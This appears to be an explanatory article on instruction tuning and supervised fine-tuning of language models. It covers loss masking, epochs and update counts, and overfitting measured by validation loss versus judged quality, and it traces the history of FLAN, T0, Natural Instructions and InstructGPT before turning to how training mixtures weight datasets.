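# Instruction tuning over several epochs: what it changes in language models and how overfitting is limited

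## What is instruction tuning, and what does training for several epochs mean?

Instruction tuning is a stage of training in which developers take a large language model that has learned only to predict text and train it further on pairs of instructions and good answers. The pairs cover many kinds of task so that the model learns to follow instructions in general. Good answers are expensive to write or filter, and the datasets are tiny compared with the text used in the first stage, so developers often train on the same examples several times. One complete pass through the dataset is called an epoch. Repeated passes get more use out of scarce data but also give the model more chances to memorise particular answers, and much of the research on the method concerns this trade-off.

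### From continuing text to answering

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers, usually billions of them) until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. To produce text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and predicts again.

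Before instruction tuning, a language model is called a pretrained or base model, and it continues documents. Suppose someone types "How do I get a coffee stain out of a wool jumper?" (the continuations here are invented for illustration). A base model might continue with "I tried cold water and it only spread. Any tips welcome!", because on the web such a question often opens a forum post. After instruction tuning, the model would more likely write "Blot it with a cool damp cloth, then dab on diluted white vinegar and rinse." The base model may well have learned the same advice, since forum threads also contain replies. But an answer is only one of many likely continuations of a bare question, and instruction tuning makes it more probable.

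The technique behind that shift is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model further to reproduce given answers to given prompts. A company could use it to teach a model one narrow job, such as sorting complaints. Instruction tuning is SFT on many tasks at once, all phrased as instructions. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) collected 1,991 such tasks from eight existing collections, including Google's FLAN. The same question about cause and effect appears in four of those collections in different forms. In one, the correct answer is the number of the right option, while in others it is the sentence itself.

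### The loss, and why the prompt does not count

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model predicts the answer. That number is the loss. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, define it as a sum with one term for each answer token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

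Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gives to the actual next token in the answer, given the prompt and the preceding answer tokens. The negative logarithm is zero when this probability is 1 and large when it is very small, so a confident mistake produces a high loss.

If a model gives the three tokens of a reference answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is the sum of their negative logarithms, 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. The product of the probabilities, 0.1, is the chance that the model would write exactly this answer, and its negative logarithm is also 2.30. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as making the reference answer more probable. If training raises the probability of the middle token from 0.25 to 0.5, the chance of the whole answer doubles and the loss drops to 1.61. At every position, the model receives the earlier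 tokens of the reference answer, even if it would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing.

This has the same form as the pretraining loss. When Iyer and colleagues tuned Meta's OPT models, they kept next-word prediction and changed only the loss calculation, which included the answer's tokens but not the instruction's. Practitioners call this masking the prompt. The prompt is still part of the input, and every prediction about the answer depends on it, but errors in predicting the prompt itself don't add to the loss.

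The usual reason for masking the prompt is that a deployed assistant has to respond to users and never has to predict what they will type. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that computing loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. For conversations with several turns, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) describes a setup that computes the loss on each of the assistant's replies, with everything said before it as context, but not on the user's messages. Newer models also call tools such as search engines or code interpreters, and the tools' output is masked too. In *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, masking leaves 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens in the SFT data to count towards the loss.

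Because the sum runs over tokens, long answers count more than short ones, and a dataset's share of the examples can differ greatly from its share of the training. In that same data, mathematics and coding-agent examples make up 18.8% of all examples but contain 49.1% of the tokens included in the sum.

Some researchers don't mask the whole prompt. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) includes the instruction's tokens in the loss and leaves out only the fixed markers of the chat format. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt tokens and answer tokens separate weights, which the conventional loss sets to 0 and 1. The paper's concern is that a model with no training signal from prompts may handle unfamiliar ones badly, while full weight on answers may encourage overfitting to common answer patterns. Masking did slightly worse in at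 least one controlled comparison. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), a Llama model trained on 30,000 synthetic examples averaged 38.7 with the prompt masked and 39.4 without masking. The gap was about two points when English and French were excluded. This result covers only one model and one dataset, and masking remains the common default.

### Batches, updates and epochs

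A training run does not work through the whole dataset before changing the model. It takes a batch, a small group of examples, and computes the loss on it. From the loss it derives a gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved. Then it moves all the weights a little way downhill. One such step is an update, and in its simplest form it reads

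$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Optimisers used in practice, such as AdamW, also rescale the step for each weight separately. If the learning rate is too small, the model barely changes, and if it is too large, training becomes unstable. Chang and colleagues found peak learning rates of 0.0003 and above consistently unstable in small trial runs, and settled on 0.00005. Fine-tuning generally uses a lower learning rate than pretraining. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the peak rate for fine-tuning is a tenth of the peak rate for pretraining the same model.

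With $N$ examples, $E$ epochs and a batch of $B$ examples, the number of updates is

$$\text{updates} = \frac{N \times E}{B}$$

Training on 13,000 examples for 16 epochs at a batch size of 32, roughly the scale of OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, takes 208,000 / 32 = 6,500 weight updates. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 examples for 15 epochs at the same batch size, which takes 15,000 / 32, or about 469 updates. The first run makes about fourteen times as many updates, although both repeat their data almost equally often. The number of epochs therefore indicates little about how much training a model has had without the dataset size and batch size.

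The formula applies when each sequence in a batch holds one example. Many current pipelines pack several short examples into one long sequence to save computing time, so counting tokens is more natural. Mellum2's batch is 64 sequences of 131,072 tokens, so one update covers about 8.4 million tokens.

Training for four epochs instead of one on the same dataset changes two things, since the model sees each example four times and also receives four times as many updates. Kopiczko and colleagues separate the two by fixing the update budget, the total number of updates in a run. With a batch size of one, a budget of 51,200 updates allows one pass over 51,200 examples or 128 passes over 400. Any difference between such runs then comes from whether examples are repeated or new, not from the amount of training.

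Epoch counts can also mislead because the learning rate changes during training. Most runs raise it briefly at the start and then lower it gradually until the end. A model saved after the second epoch of an eight-epoch run has therefore trained mostly at high learning rates, and it differs from a model whose whole schedule was two epochs long. Careful researchers train a separate model for each epoch count they compare. Developers also don't always keep the model from the end of a run. Chang and colleagues trained for three epochs and 7,112 updates but used the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from update 3,799, about 1.6 epochs in. Zhou and colleagues chose a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth of their 15 epochs.

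### Measuring whether training has worked

The loss on the training examples nearly always falls with more passes, so it is a weak guide to how well the model handles new problems. In the Amazon run, the loss averaged 0.42 per token at the end of the first epoch, then dropped in a step at each epoch boundary, to 0.38 and finally 0.34. This means the probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 66% to about 71% (as a geometric mean). Meanwhile, its scores on separate tests of mathematics, science and instruction following stayed flat.

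Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and use them to measure validation loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the reference answers in those examples. Measuring it takes little compute and needs no judge, because the model only assigns probabilities to existing text.

Judged quality is how good the model's own written answers are, as rated by people, by another language model, or by a reward model (a model trained on human comparisons to score answers). O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a study from the AI infrastructure company Baseten, measure both on the same models. For judged quality, each model writes a new final reply to 200 test conversations per dataset, and GPT-5.5 grades the replies by criteria drawn up with the customer whose task it is. Such ratings are somewhat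 noisy. When Zhou and colleagues asked people which of two answers was better, crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them called a tie.

Validation loss can worsen over further epochs while judged quality improves. A good answer worded differently from the reference can have a low probability, yet a judge may still rate it highly. Overfitting means fitting the training examples in ways that make the model worse on new ones. A model may have overfitted by its validation loss while people still prefer its answers, so a claim of overfitting needs to include the measurement used. Judged by its flat test scores, the Amazon run had not overfitted by the third epoch, though the later passes had improved it little.

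A regulariser is any change to training meant to limit overfitting. Weight decay, for example, pulls the network's weights slightly towards zero at every update. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network's internal signals during training. Stopping training early is also a regulariser, and it adds no training time.

### Where the stage sits in current training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, begins with pretraining on about 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages of text prediction follow, one on selected material such as mathematics and code (mid-training) and one on long documents. The model then goes through SFT on about 2.27 million examples for two epochs. The team chose two epochs "to avoid overfitting".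 The report lists 45.4 billion tokens for this stage, less than a hundredth of the pretraining text.

After SFT, the Olmo team trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is updated to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Automatic checks score the answers that can be verified, and a language model scores the rest. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model solved 57.6% after SFT, 62.7% after the training on pairs and 64.6% after reinforcement learning, so most of the final score was in place before the later stages began.

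Chang and colleagues go further and describe SFT as a stage that builds capability, rather than just a warm-up. It is the first of eight stages in their recipe and uses 9.01 million examples, three epochs and a batch size of 4,096. The other seven stages all use reinforcement learning. They compared their model after SFT alone with GLM-4.5-Air, another developer's finished model built from the same base model. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions such as a word limit, the SFT model scored 88.3 and GLM-4.5-Air scored 83.0. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the SFT model scored 68.2 and GLM-4.5-Air scored 73.9. The comparison cannot isolate what SFT contributes, because the two models differ in their data as well as their training stages, but it does show how well a model can perform before any reinforcement learning. SFT also prepares the model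 for reinforcement learning by teaching it an answer format that automatic checkers can read and by making it succeed often enough to receive rewards.

Models sometimes go through SFT and reinforcement learning more than once. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 went through a small round of SFT, then reinforcement learning, then a second round of SFT, and then reinforcement learning again. The training data for the second SFT round included the model's own best outputs so far.

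Sixteen passes would be unusual in these large pipelines. Mellum2 was trained for three, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports the best performance after about one and a half. Datasets of millions of examples need less repetition than a set of 1,000, though the best number of passes does not depend on size alone.

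## Where did instruction tuning come from?

Instruction tuning has two origins. In 2021, researchers at universities and Google rewrote existing public datasets as instructions to help language models handle kinds of tasks absent from their training. In 2022, OpenAI published a method for making a model follow its customers' requests, which began with hired contractors writing good answers by hand. Both groups used supervised fine-tuning on many tasks at once, but their data was very different. OpenAI's paper also reported a puzzling observation about training on the same data repeatedly.

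### Rewriting public datasets as instructions

In 2020 OpenAI showed with GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters (weights), that a language model can perform a task after being given a few worked examples in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. GPT-3 did much worse on tasks such as reading comprehension with zero-shot prompting, which provides no examples. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) suggested that prompts without examples differ too much from the text used in pretraining. To address this, they fine-tuned a model on such prompts and named it FLAN.

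"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" started from LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter Google base model pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens. The training data came from 62 public datasets, grouped into 12 clusters by type of task, including translation, sentiment analysis, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

These datasets held inputs and answers but no instructions, so the team wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. A template is a fixed wording with a gap for the example. One for a translation dataset might read "Translate this sentence into French", followed by a gap for the sentence. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a dataset of film reviews marked positive or negative could also supply requests to write a review. The training program picked one of the ten at random for each example.

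If the answer had to be one of a few labels, the prompt ended with a list of them. Without the list, a model might spread its probability over "yes", "correct" and other ways of agreeing, which could make "yes" less probable than "no".

Wei and colleagues trained the model for 30,000 updates of 8,192 tokens each, for a total of about 246 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the pretraining text. Training took some 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips. The team kept at most 30,000 examples from any dataset and gave no dataset extra weight for examples beyond its first 3,000, so an example in a dataset of 3,000 came up ten times as often as one in a dataset of 30,000. A single epoch count would therefore describe the run poorly. The team evaluated the model after the last update, without choosing among checkpoints.

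### When a task counts as unseen

Some earlier studies counted a dataset as unseen if that particular dataset was missing from training. Under this definition, a model could train on one natural language inference dataset and be tested on another. If it did well, researchers could not tell whether it had learned to follow instructions or had only learned inference.

Wei and colleagues set a stricter rule, counting a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from any cluster to which that dataset belonged. To test inference, they trained a model without any inference datasets, and to test translation, they trained another without any translation data. FLAN is therefore a family of models, one for each cluster under test. The team also left out clusters that were too similar to the one being tested, such as paraphrase detection when they tested inference.

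The rule depends on how people group tasks into clusters, which the team acknowledged is partly subjective. It also applies only to the fine-tuning data. LaMDA-PT was pretrained on a large part of the web, which contains translations and quizzes with answers, so "unseen" means only that a task was absent from instruction tuning. A check for test examples that had leaked into the pretraining text found no sign that they affected the results much.

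### What FLAN gained

With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 datasets it also beat GPT-3 with examples. These counts use whichever template had worked best on a separate development set. GPT-3 is also a different model with different pretraining data, so comparing FLAN with its own base model is a better test of the tuning itself. That comparison is particularly clear in the translation scores, which are in BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely the wording matches a human translation. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates.

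| Translation | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, five examples | FLAN, no examples | GPT-3, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 21.2 |
| German to English | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 27.2 |
| Romanian to English | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 14.1 |

Tuning LaMDA-PT on other tasks raised its French translation score from 7.2 to 35.5, but five examples in the prompt had already brought the untuned model to 34.7. The untuned model could already translate from French, but it could not reliably identify translation as the task from a prompt without examples. Tuning on other kinds of instruction corrected most of this problem. Part of the gain may come from the prompts, because FLAN, the tuned model, received instructions, while the untuned model received prompts written for GPT-3 because the team considered it unsuited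 to plain instructions.

Adding examples to the instructions still raised FLAN's scores on every task cluster the team tested, and it made the choice of template matter less.

### What FLAN depended on, and where it failed

The team then varied one factor at a time. They first held out inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (factual questions with no source text to consult), and trained on one to seven of the other clusters. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. Because they added the clusters with the most tasks first, the experiment can't show which cluster helped most.

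Another experiment tested whether the instructions mattered, since training on many tasks might be enough by itself. One version of the model was trained on bare inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. Another was trained with only a tag before each input, naming the task and dataset. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on held-out clusters. The comparison is a little unfair to the first model, because it was given no instructions until the test. But the team tested the second model with tags as well as with instructions, and it still did worse than FLAN.

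Surprisingly, the effect of tuning depended on model size. Tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it for those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

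FLAN's finding that instruction tuning harms smaller models has not held up as a general rule. Two other projects from 2021, described below, improved performance on unseen tasks with models of 11 billion and 140 million parameters. Developers now routinely instruction-tune small models, including the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which is below the size at which FLAN's tuning did harm. The finding is better read as a result about one family of models and one collection of short academic tasks.

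FLAN also did little for tasks that already resembled pretraining. Seven tests of commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to) only required the model to finish a sentence or paragraph, and FLAN beat its base model on three of them. An instruction adds almost nothing to such tasks because a base model already continues text. This fits the translation scores, where the gains came from telling the model which task to do.

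### Natural Instructions and T0

FLAN's instructions were mostly a single sentence, written after the datasets already existed. Researchers often build datasets by paying people online to write questions or label text, and they give these workers written directions. Earlier in 2021, in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues had collected the directions used to create nine datasets. They split the directions into separate steps, which gave 61 tasks and 193,000 examples, and called the collection Natural Instructions.

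A typical entry has a definition of about 65 tokens, warnings about what to avoid, and good and bad sample answers with reasons. One dataset of science questions became six tasks, including combining two facts and writing a plausible wrong answer.

Mishra and colleagues trained BART, a small model from Facebook, on 49 tasks and tested it on the other 12. It did 19% better on unseen tasks when its input included the instructions. Adding more training tasks helped only the model given instructions, which agrees with FLAN's experiment. This split was less strict than Google's because the 12 test tasks came from the same six broad categories as the training tasks, but the team also ran tests that left out a whole category or source dataset. Even the better model remained far below the team's estimate of what was possible. Human volunteers who followed the same instructions got more than 96% of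 a sample right.

T0 came from BigScience, an open research collaboration, and resembled FLAN much more closely. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, also used 62 datasets in 12 groups, though not the same ones. They invited other researchers to contribute prompts, and 36 people from 24 institutions did. Each prompt had to be grammatical and make sense to a fluent English speaker new to the task, and the team reworded prompts that required counting or numbered positions in ordinary language. Otherwise they encouraged contributors to vary their style, because models of the time were very sensitive to wording. In their experiments, training on more prompts per dataset raised the typical score on held-out tasks and made scores vary less between wordings.

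T0 has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size. It is built on T5, an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network reads the prompt and another writes the answer. The team kept four types of task out of training, including inference, which they chose partly because people can do it without practice. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from those four types.

The BigScience team also chose its final model more carefully than most. It took the checkpoint that scored best on validation examples from the training datasets, so the held-out tasks did not influence the choice. It trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, following standard practice for T5.

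### The other line: learning from human feedback

All three of these projects relied on datasets with known answers, which makes scoring easy. OpenAI's researchers had been working on tasks with no answer key. They collected demonstrations (answers written by people), fine-tuned a model on them, and then improved it using people's judgements of its output.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A book is too long for GPT-3 to read at once, so the model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the full book. In the first stage of training, the model learned from summaries written by labellers. The team called this behavioural cloning, which is the same as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, labellers compared pairs of the model's summaries. The team trained a reward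 model on these choices and used its scores for reinforcement learning.

One of their experiments helps explain why OpenAI treated SFT as only a first step. Using a model with 6 billion parameters, the team tested whether it was more useful to collect more demonstrations or to add comparisons. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons gave about the same quality as SFT on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, reinforcement learning clearly beat SFT on 20,000 demonstrations. Labellers also took about a third as long to make a comparison as to write a demonstration. On this task, then, demonstrations were the most useful data to collect at first, but comparisons became more useful once there were enough demonstrations.

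InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to nearly any request a customer might make. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and employed about 40 contractors as labellers.

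### Where InstructGPT's 13,000 prompts came from

The project needed examples of people giving instructions to a model, but GPT-3's customers rarely wrote that way. They had learned to write the opening of a document and let the model continue it. The labellers therefore had to invent the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some combined an instruction with several sample questions and answers, and some were based on uses customers had described when applying for access.

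OpenAI trained an early model on this material and let customers try it on a web page. The team added some of the customers' instructions to the dataset. It kept at most 200 prompts per user, removed personal details, and made sure that no user appeared in both the training and the test data.

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set for InstructGPT held 12,725 prompts, each with an answer from a labeller. Labellers also wrote 11,295 of the prompts (89%) and customers wrote the other 1,430, although descriptions of InstructGPT often give the impression that it learned mainly from customers' requests. Half of the answers to the labellers' own prompts were 18 tokens or less, and all the answers together came to roughly 560,000 tokens, about as much text as four or five novels.

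### The supervised recipe

Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs with a residual dropout of 0.2, which randomly zeroed a fifth of what each layer adds to the model's running representation. They used a batch size of 32 for the two smaller models and 8 for the largest, which has 175 billion parameters. The largest model therefore received about 25,000 updates, four times as many as the smaller ones received from the same data.

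The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. It finished at a tenth of its starting value $\eta_0$, so at update $t$ of $T$ it was

$$\eta(t) = \eta_0\left[0.1 + 0.45\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)\right]$$

Halfway through, this gives 55% of the starting rate. After the first of 16 epochs it still gives 99%.

The team tried seven starting learning rates for the smaller models and five for the largest. It settled on sixteen epochs through a geometric search, in which each value tried is a fixed multiple of the one before, as in 1, 2, 4, 8.

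The team chose each final model by having the candidates answer validation prompts and taking the one whose answers the reward model scored highest. It had found that this score predicted human preference better than validation loss did. For the largest model, the supervised stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

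### Overfitted after one epoch, better after sixteen

These models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, meaning that further training made the labellers' reference answers to new prompts less probable. Yet training for more epochs raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would have produced a model that people liked less.

The agreement between the reward model's scores and the human ratings matters because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a team that selects models by those scores will naturally end up with high ones. The human ratings make it much harder to attribute the improvement to a quirk of the reward model.

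Still, the evidence for this result is thin, given that it bears directly on how long to train. The paper reports it in one sentence, with no curve and no numbers for the size of either effect. It is also unclear whether "after 1 epoch" describes a checkpoint from a long run or a complete run of one epoch, which can be quite different models.

Ouyang and colleagues say that Wu's team also saw the overfitting. Wu and colleagues are less explicit in their paper on summarising books, where they state that they trained both their supervised models and their reward models for one epoch, with settings from an earlier OpenAI summarisation project. One epoch would be a sensible choice if the models overfitted quickly, but the choice doesn't show that they did. The two papers share several authors, who may well have known of results that the first paper left out, but the claim that both teams saw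 overfitting rests on the later paper alone.

### One epoch for the reward model

The same team found that extra epochs were plainly bad for the reward model. This model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$. For a pair in which a labeller preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

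Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings from labellers, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. At first the team shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as a separate example. No pair occurred twice, but a single epoch could use the same answer in eight different updates, and the reward model overfitted before it had finished one pass. The team solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update, which also saved computing time because the model had to read each answer only once. Even then they stopped after one epoch, since further passes quickly and visibly worsened the validation loss.

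One group of researchers trained an SFT model for 16 epochs but a reward model for only one, although both were built from the GPT-3 family and trained on data from the same labellers. A likely reason is that validation loss directly measures how well a reward model predicts which answer a labeller will prefer, which is all it is meant to do. An SFT model is meant to write good answers, but its validation loss measures the probability it assigns to answers someone else wrote.

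### The model that went on to reinforcement learning

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from a separate set of SFT models, not the 16-epoch ones. The team trained the separate models for only two epochs and mixed in 10% pretraining data because this helped the later stage. It chose their learning rates by the loss on demonstrations and pretraining text, the kind of measure it had decided not to use for the 16-epoch models. The team also tried training for one epoch and using 0% or 50% pretraining data. Only the 10% share stood out, and the final results did not seem to depend much on these choices.

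InstructGPT is limited evidence for training over many epochs. Sixteen epochs gave the best model when supervised training was the last step, but two were enough when reinforcement learning followed. The finished models, which earned InstructGPT its reputation, had a short supervised stage and a long reinforcement learning stage. For the largest model, the second stage used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, twelve times as much as the 16-epoch supervised run.

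The finished InstructGPT models were trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, so their results can't be credited to SFT alone. Labellers preferred the finished 175-billion-parameter model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt in 71%. They also preferred the finished 1.3-billion-parameter model to GPT-3 at 175 billion. Plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt did better, the SFT models did better still, and the models after reinforcement learning did best. SFT therefore helped more than careful prompting, and reinforcement learning added another large improvement, with labellers preferring the finished model to the SFT model of the same size 73% of the time.

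### Benchmark tasks against users' requests

Because the public instruction datasets were available, OpenAI could compare the two approaches. It fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on the data for T0++, a version of T0 with extra datasets. It trained on about a million examples from each without repeating any. For both models, it chose the checkpoint with the highest reward model score, which came after 896,000 examples. On the FLAN data, the reward had levelled off after about 400,000 examples, so longer training would probably not have changed the outcome.

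Labellers then rated answers to requests from customers whose prompts had not been in the training data. The two models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with its few-shot prompt, but the paper calls them "slightly worse" than OpenAI's SFT model. Win rates in a longer version of the paper by Ouyang and colleagues suggest a wider gap. Labellers preferred the model tuned on FLAN data to the SFT model in 29.8% of comparisons, and the one tuned on T0 data in 26.8%.

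Neither side of this comparison used reinforcement learning, so it isolates the data and how each model trained on it. The SFT model saw about a seventieth as many different examples as each of the others. Over all 16 passes, it processed about 204,000 examples, less than a quarter of the 896,000 in each of the other runs.

Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons for the result. First, academic datasets tend to contain tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. About 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming, such as advertisements, stories and lists of ideas, which rarely have one right answer. Second, a public dataset may contain thousands of examples of the same kind of question, and it's hard to collect datasets that cover everything users think of.

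The test favoured OpenAI's model in some respects. Its training prompts came from the same customers' requests or imitated them, and the labellers who wrote its answers belonged to the team that did much of the rating. A separate group of labellers, who had written none of the training data, ranked OpenAI's models in much the same way, so personal taste is an unlikely explanation. The match between training and test prompts still gave the model an advantage, but that match is central to the result. FLAN and T0 had shown that a model can learn to follow instructions for academic tasks it has never practised, but that skill carried over only partly to what customers wanted.

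The public datasets were still useful, since people sometimes want a text classified or a question answered from a document. OpenAI's researchers expected the most broadly capable model to come from combining both kinds of data.

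## How are public and private data combined in a training mixture?

A mixture is the set of datasets a model trains on together and the share given to each. A large training run may now draw on twenty or more datasets. Developers choose the datasets and their shares, and those choices also determine how often the model sees each example, which can differ greatly between datasets in the same run.

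### Where the examples come from

Public task collections, such as FLAN's, supply many kinds of task with known answers, but the tasks are mostly academic and the answers short. The collections also overlap, so merging them adds less variety than you would expect from their task counts. Iyer and colleagues merged eight collections for OPT-IML and found popular datasets such as SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, in almost every one.

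Public conversation datasets contain requests in people's own words. WildChat records real users' chats with ChatGPT, and volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant conversations. Such data needs cleaning. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed or thinned out WildChat requests that did not suit their model, including requests for images and bare greetings, and found that the model behaved better in informal tests.

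Companies can also use private data. A laboratory can commission demonstrations, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and so choose the subjects and the standard of the answers, but human writing is slow and expensive. A laboratory with a popular product can also collect its users' prompts, which show what people ask for but come without good answers and may contain personal details. A retailer or a bank has in-house data about its products and procedures that no public dataset covers, but further training on such narrow data may make a model worse at general tasks.

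Text generated by other models can fill almost any gap cheaply, but it carries over those models' mistakes and tendencies. Chinese models generated many of the answers in Olmo 3's training data, and the team filtered out those that mentioned other AI developers, repeated themselves or reflected Chinese political values. Private data can also be generated by models. *A Teacher Is Worth A Million Instructions* (Kothari, Nayak and colleagues, 2024), from the Indian online retailer Flipkart, used 5,000 in-house examples, all generated by GPT-4.

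The choice of model to write the answers can matter a great deal. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) compares versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each tuned on 500,000 conversations with answers from a different source. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges each version's answers, the version trained on answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.7. Versions trained on answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a small Llama model scored 19.5 and 21.0, and one trained on a blend of those two sources scored lower, at 18.6. On most of the other tests the differences were small.

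### Weighting datasets by size, with a cap

The simplest rule is to draw examples in proportion to the size of each dataset, so that every example is equally likely to come up. A dataset of a million examples then crowds out one of a thousand. Google's researchers dealt with this in T5 and FLAN by counting each dataset's size only up to a maximum, the cap. If dataset $i$ has $n_i$ examples and the cap is $K$, its share of the draws is

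$$w_i = \frac{\min(n_i, K)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, K)}$$

Over $D$ draws in total, the model makes $D\,w_i / n_i$ passes over that dataset.

Suppose a mixture has three datasets, with 30,000, 3,000 and 300 examples, and the cap is 3,000. The capped sizes are 3,000, 3,000 and 300, which add up to 6,300. In a run of 63,000 draws, the two larger datasets get 30,000 draws each and the smallest gets 3,000. The model therefore sees the largest dataset once and the other two ten times. Other caps give very different results for the same 63,000 draws:

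| Cap | Passes over 30,000 examples | Passes over 3,000 examples | Passes over 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 300 | 0.7 | 7 | 70 |

All datasets at or below the cap get the same number of passes, and larger ones get fewer. Dividing the run's 63,000 draws by its 33,300 examples gives a single epoch count of 1.9, which, as with FLAN, doesn't show these differences.

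If the program draws each example at random, these figures are averages, and one "pass" over the 30,000 examples would miss about 37% of them and repeat others. Shuffling each dataset and working through it in order avoids this.

### How OPT-IML's developers chose their mixture

Iyer and colleagues tested the cap and several other choices on one model, Meta's OPT with 30 billion parameters. They assigned 1,545 tasks, with 17.9 million examples, to training and kept others for evaluation. To look for leaks, they compared training tasks with evaluation tasks, then read through about 14,000 pairs in which more than 1% of the evaluation examples shared a run of 13 words with the training data.

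The evaluation measured generalisation at three levels. The easiest test used new examples of tasks from training. A harder one used new tasks from categories in the training data, such as an unfamiliar question-answering dataset. The hardest used categories absent from training, including word analogies and grammar correction. A change to the mixture was worthwhile if it improved scores on new tasks and categories without lowering them on familiar tasks.

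To choose the cap, the team trained a version for 4,000 updates with each power of two from 128 to 16,384 as the cap, and another with a cap of a million. The last was effectively uncapped, since no task had more than 100,000 examples, and it had a lower average than every capped version. The team adopted a cap of 4,096, which had the best average and which about half the datasets reached. Lowering the cap further made little difference, and a cap of 128 did almost as well.

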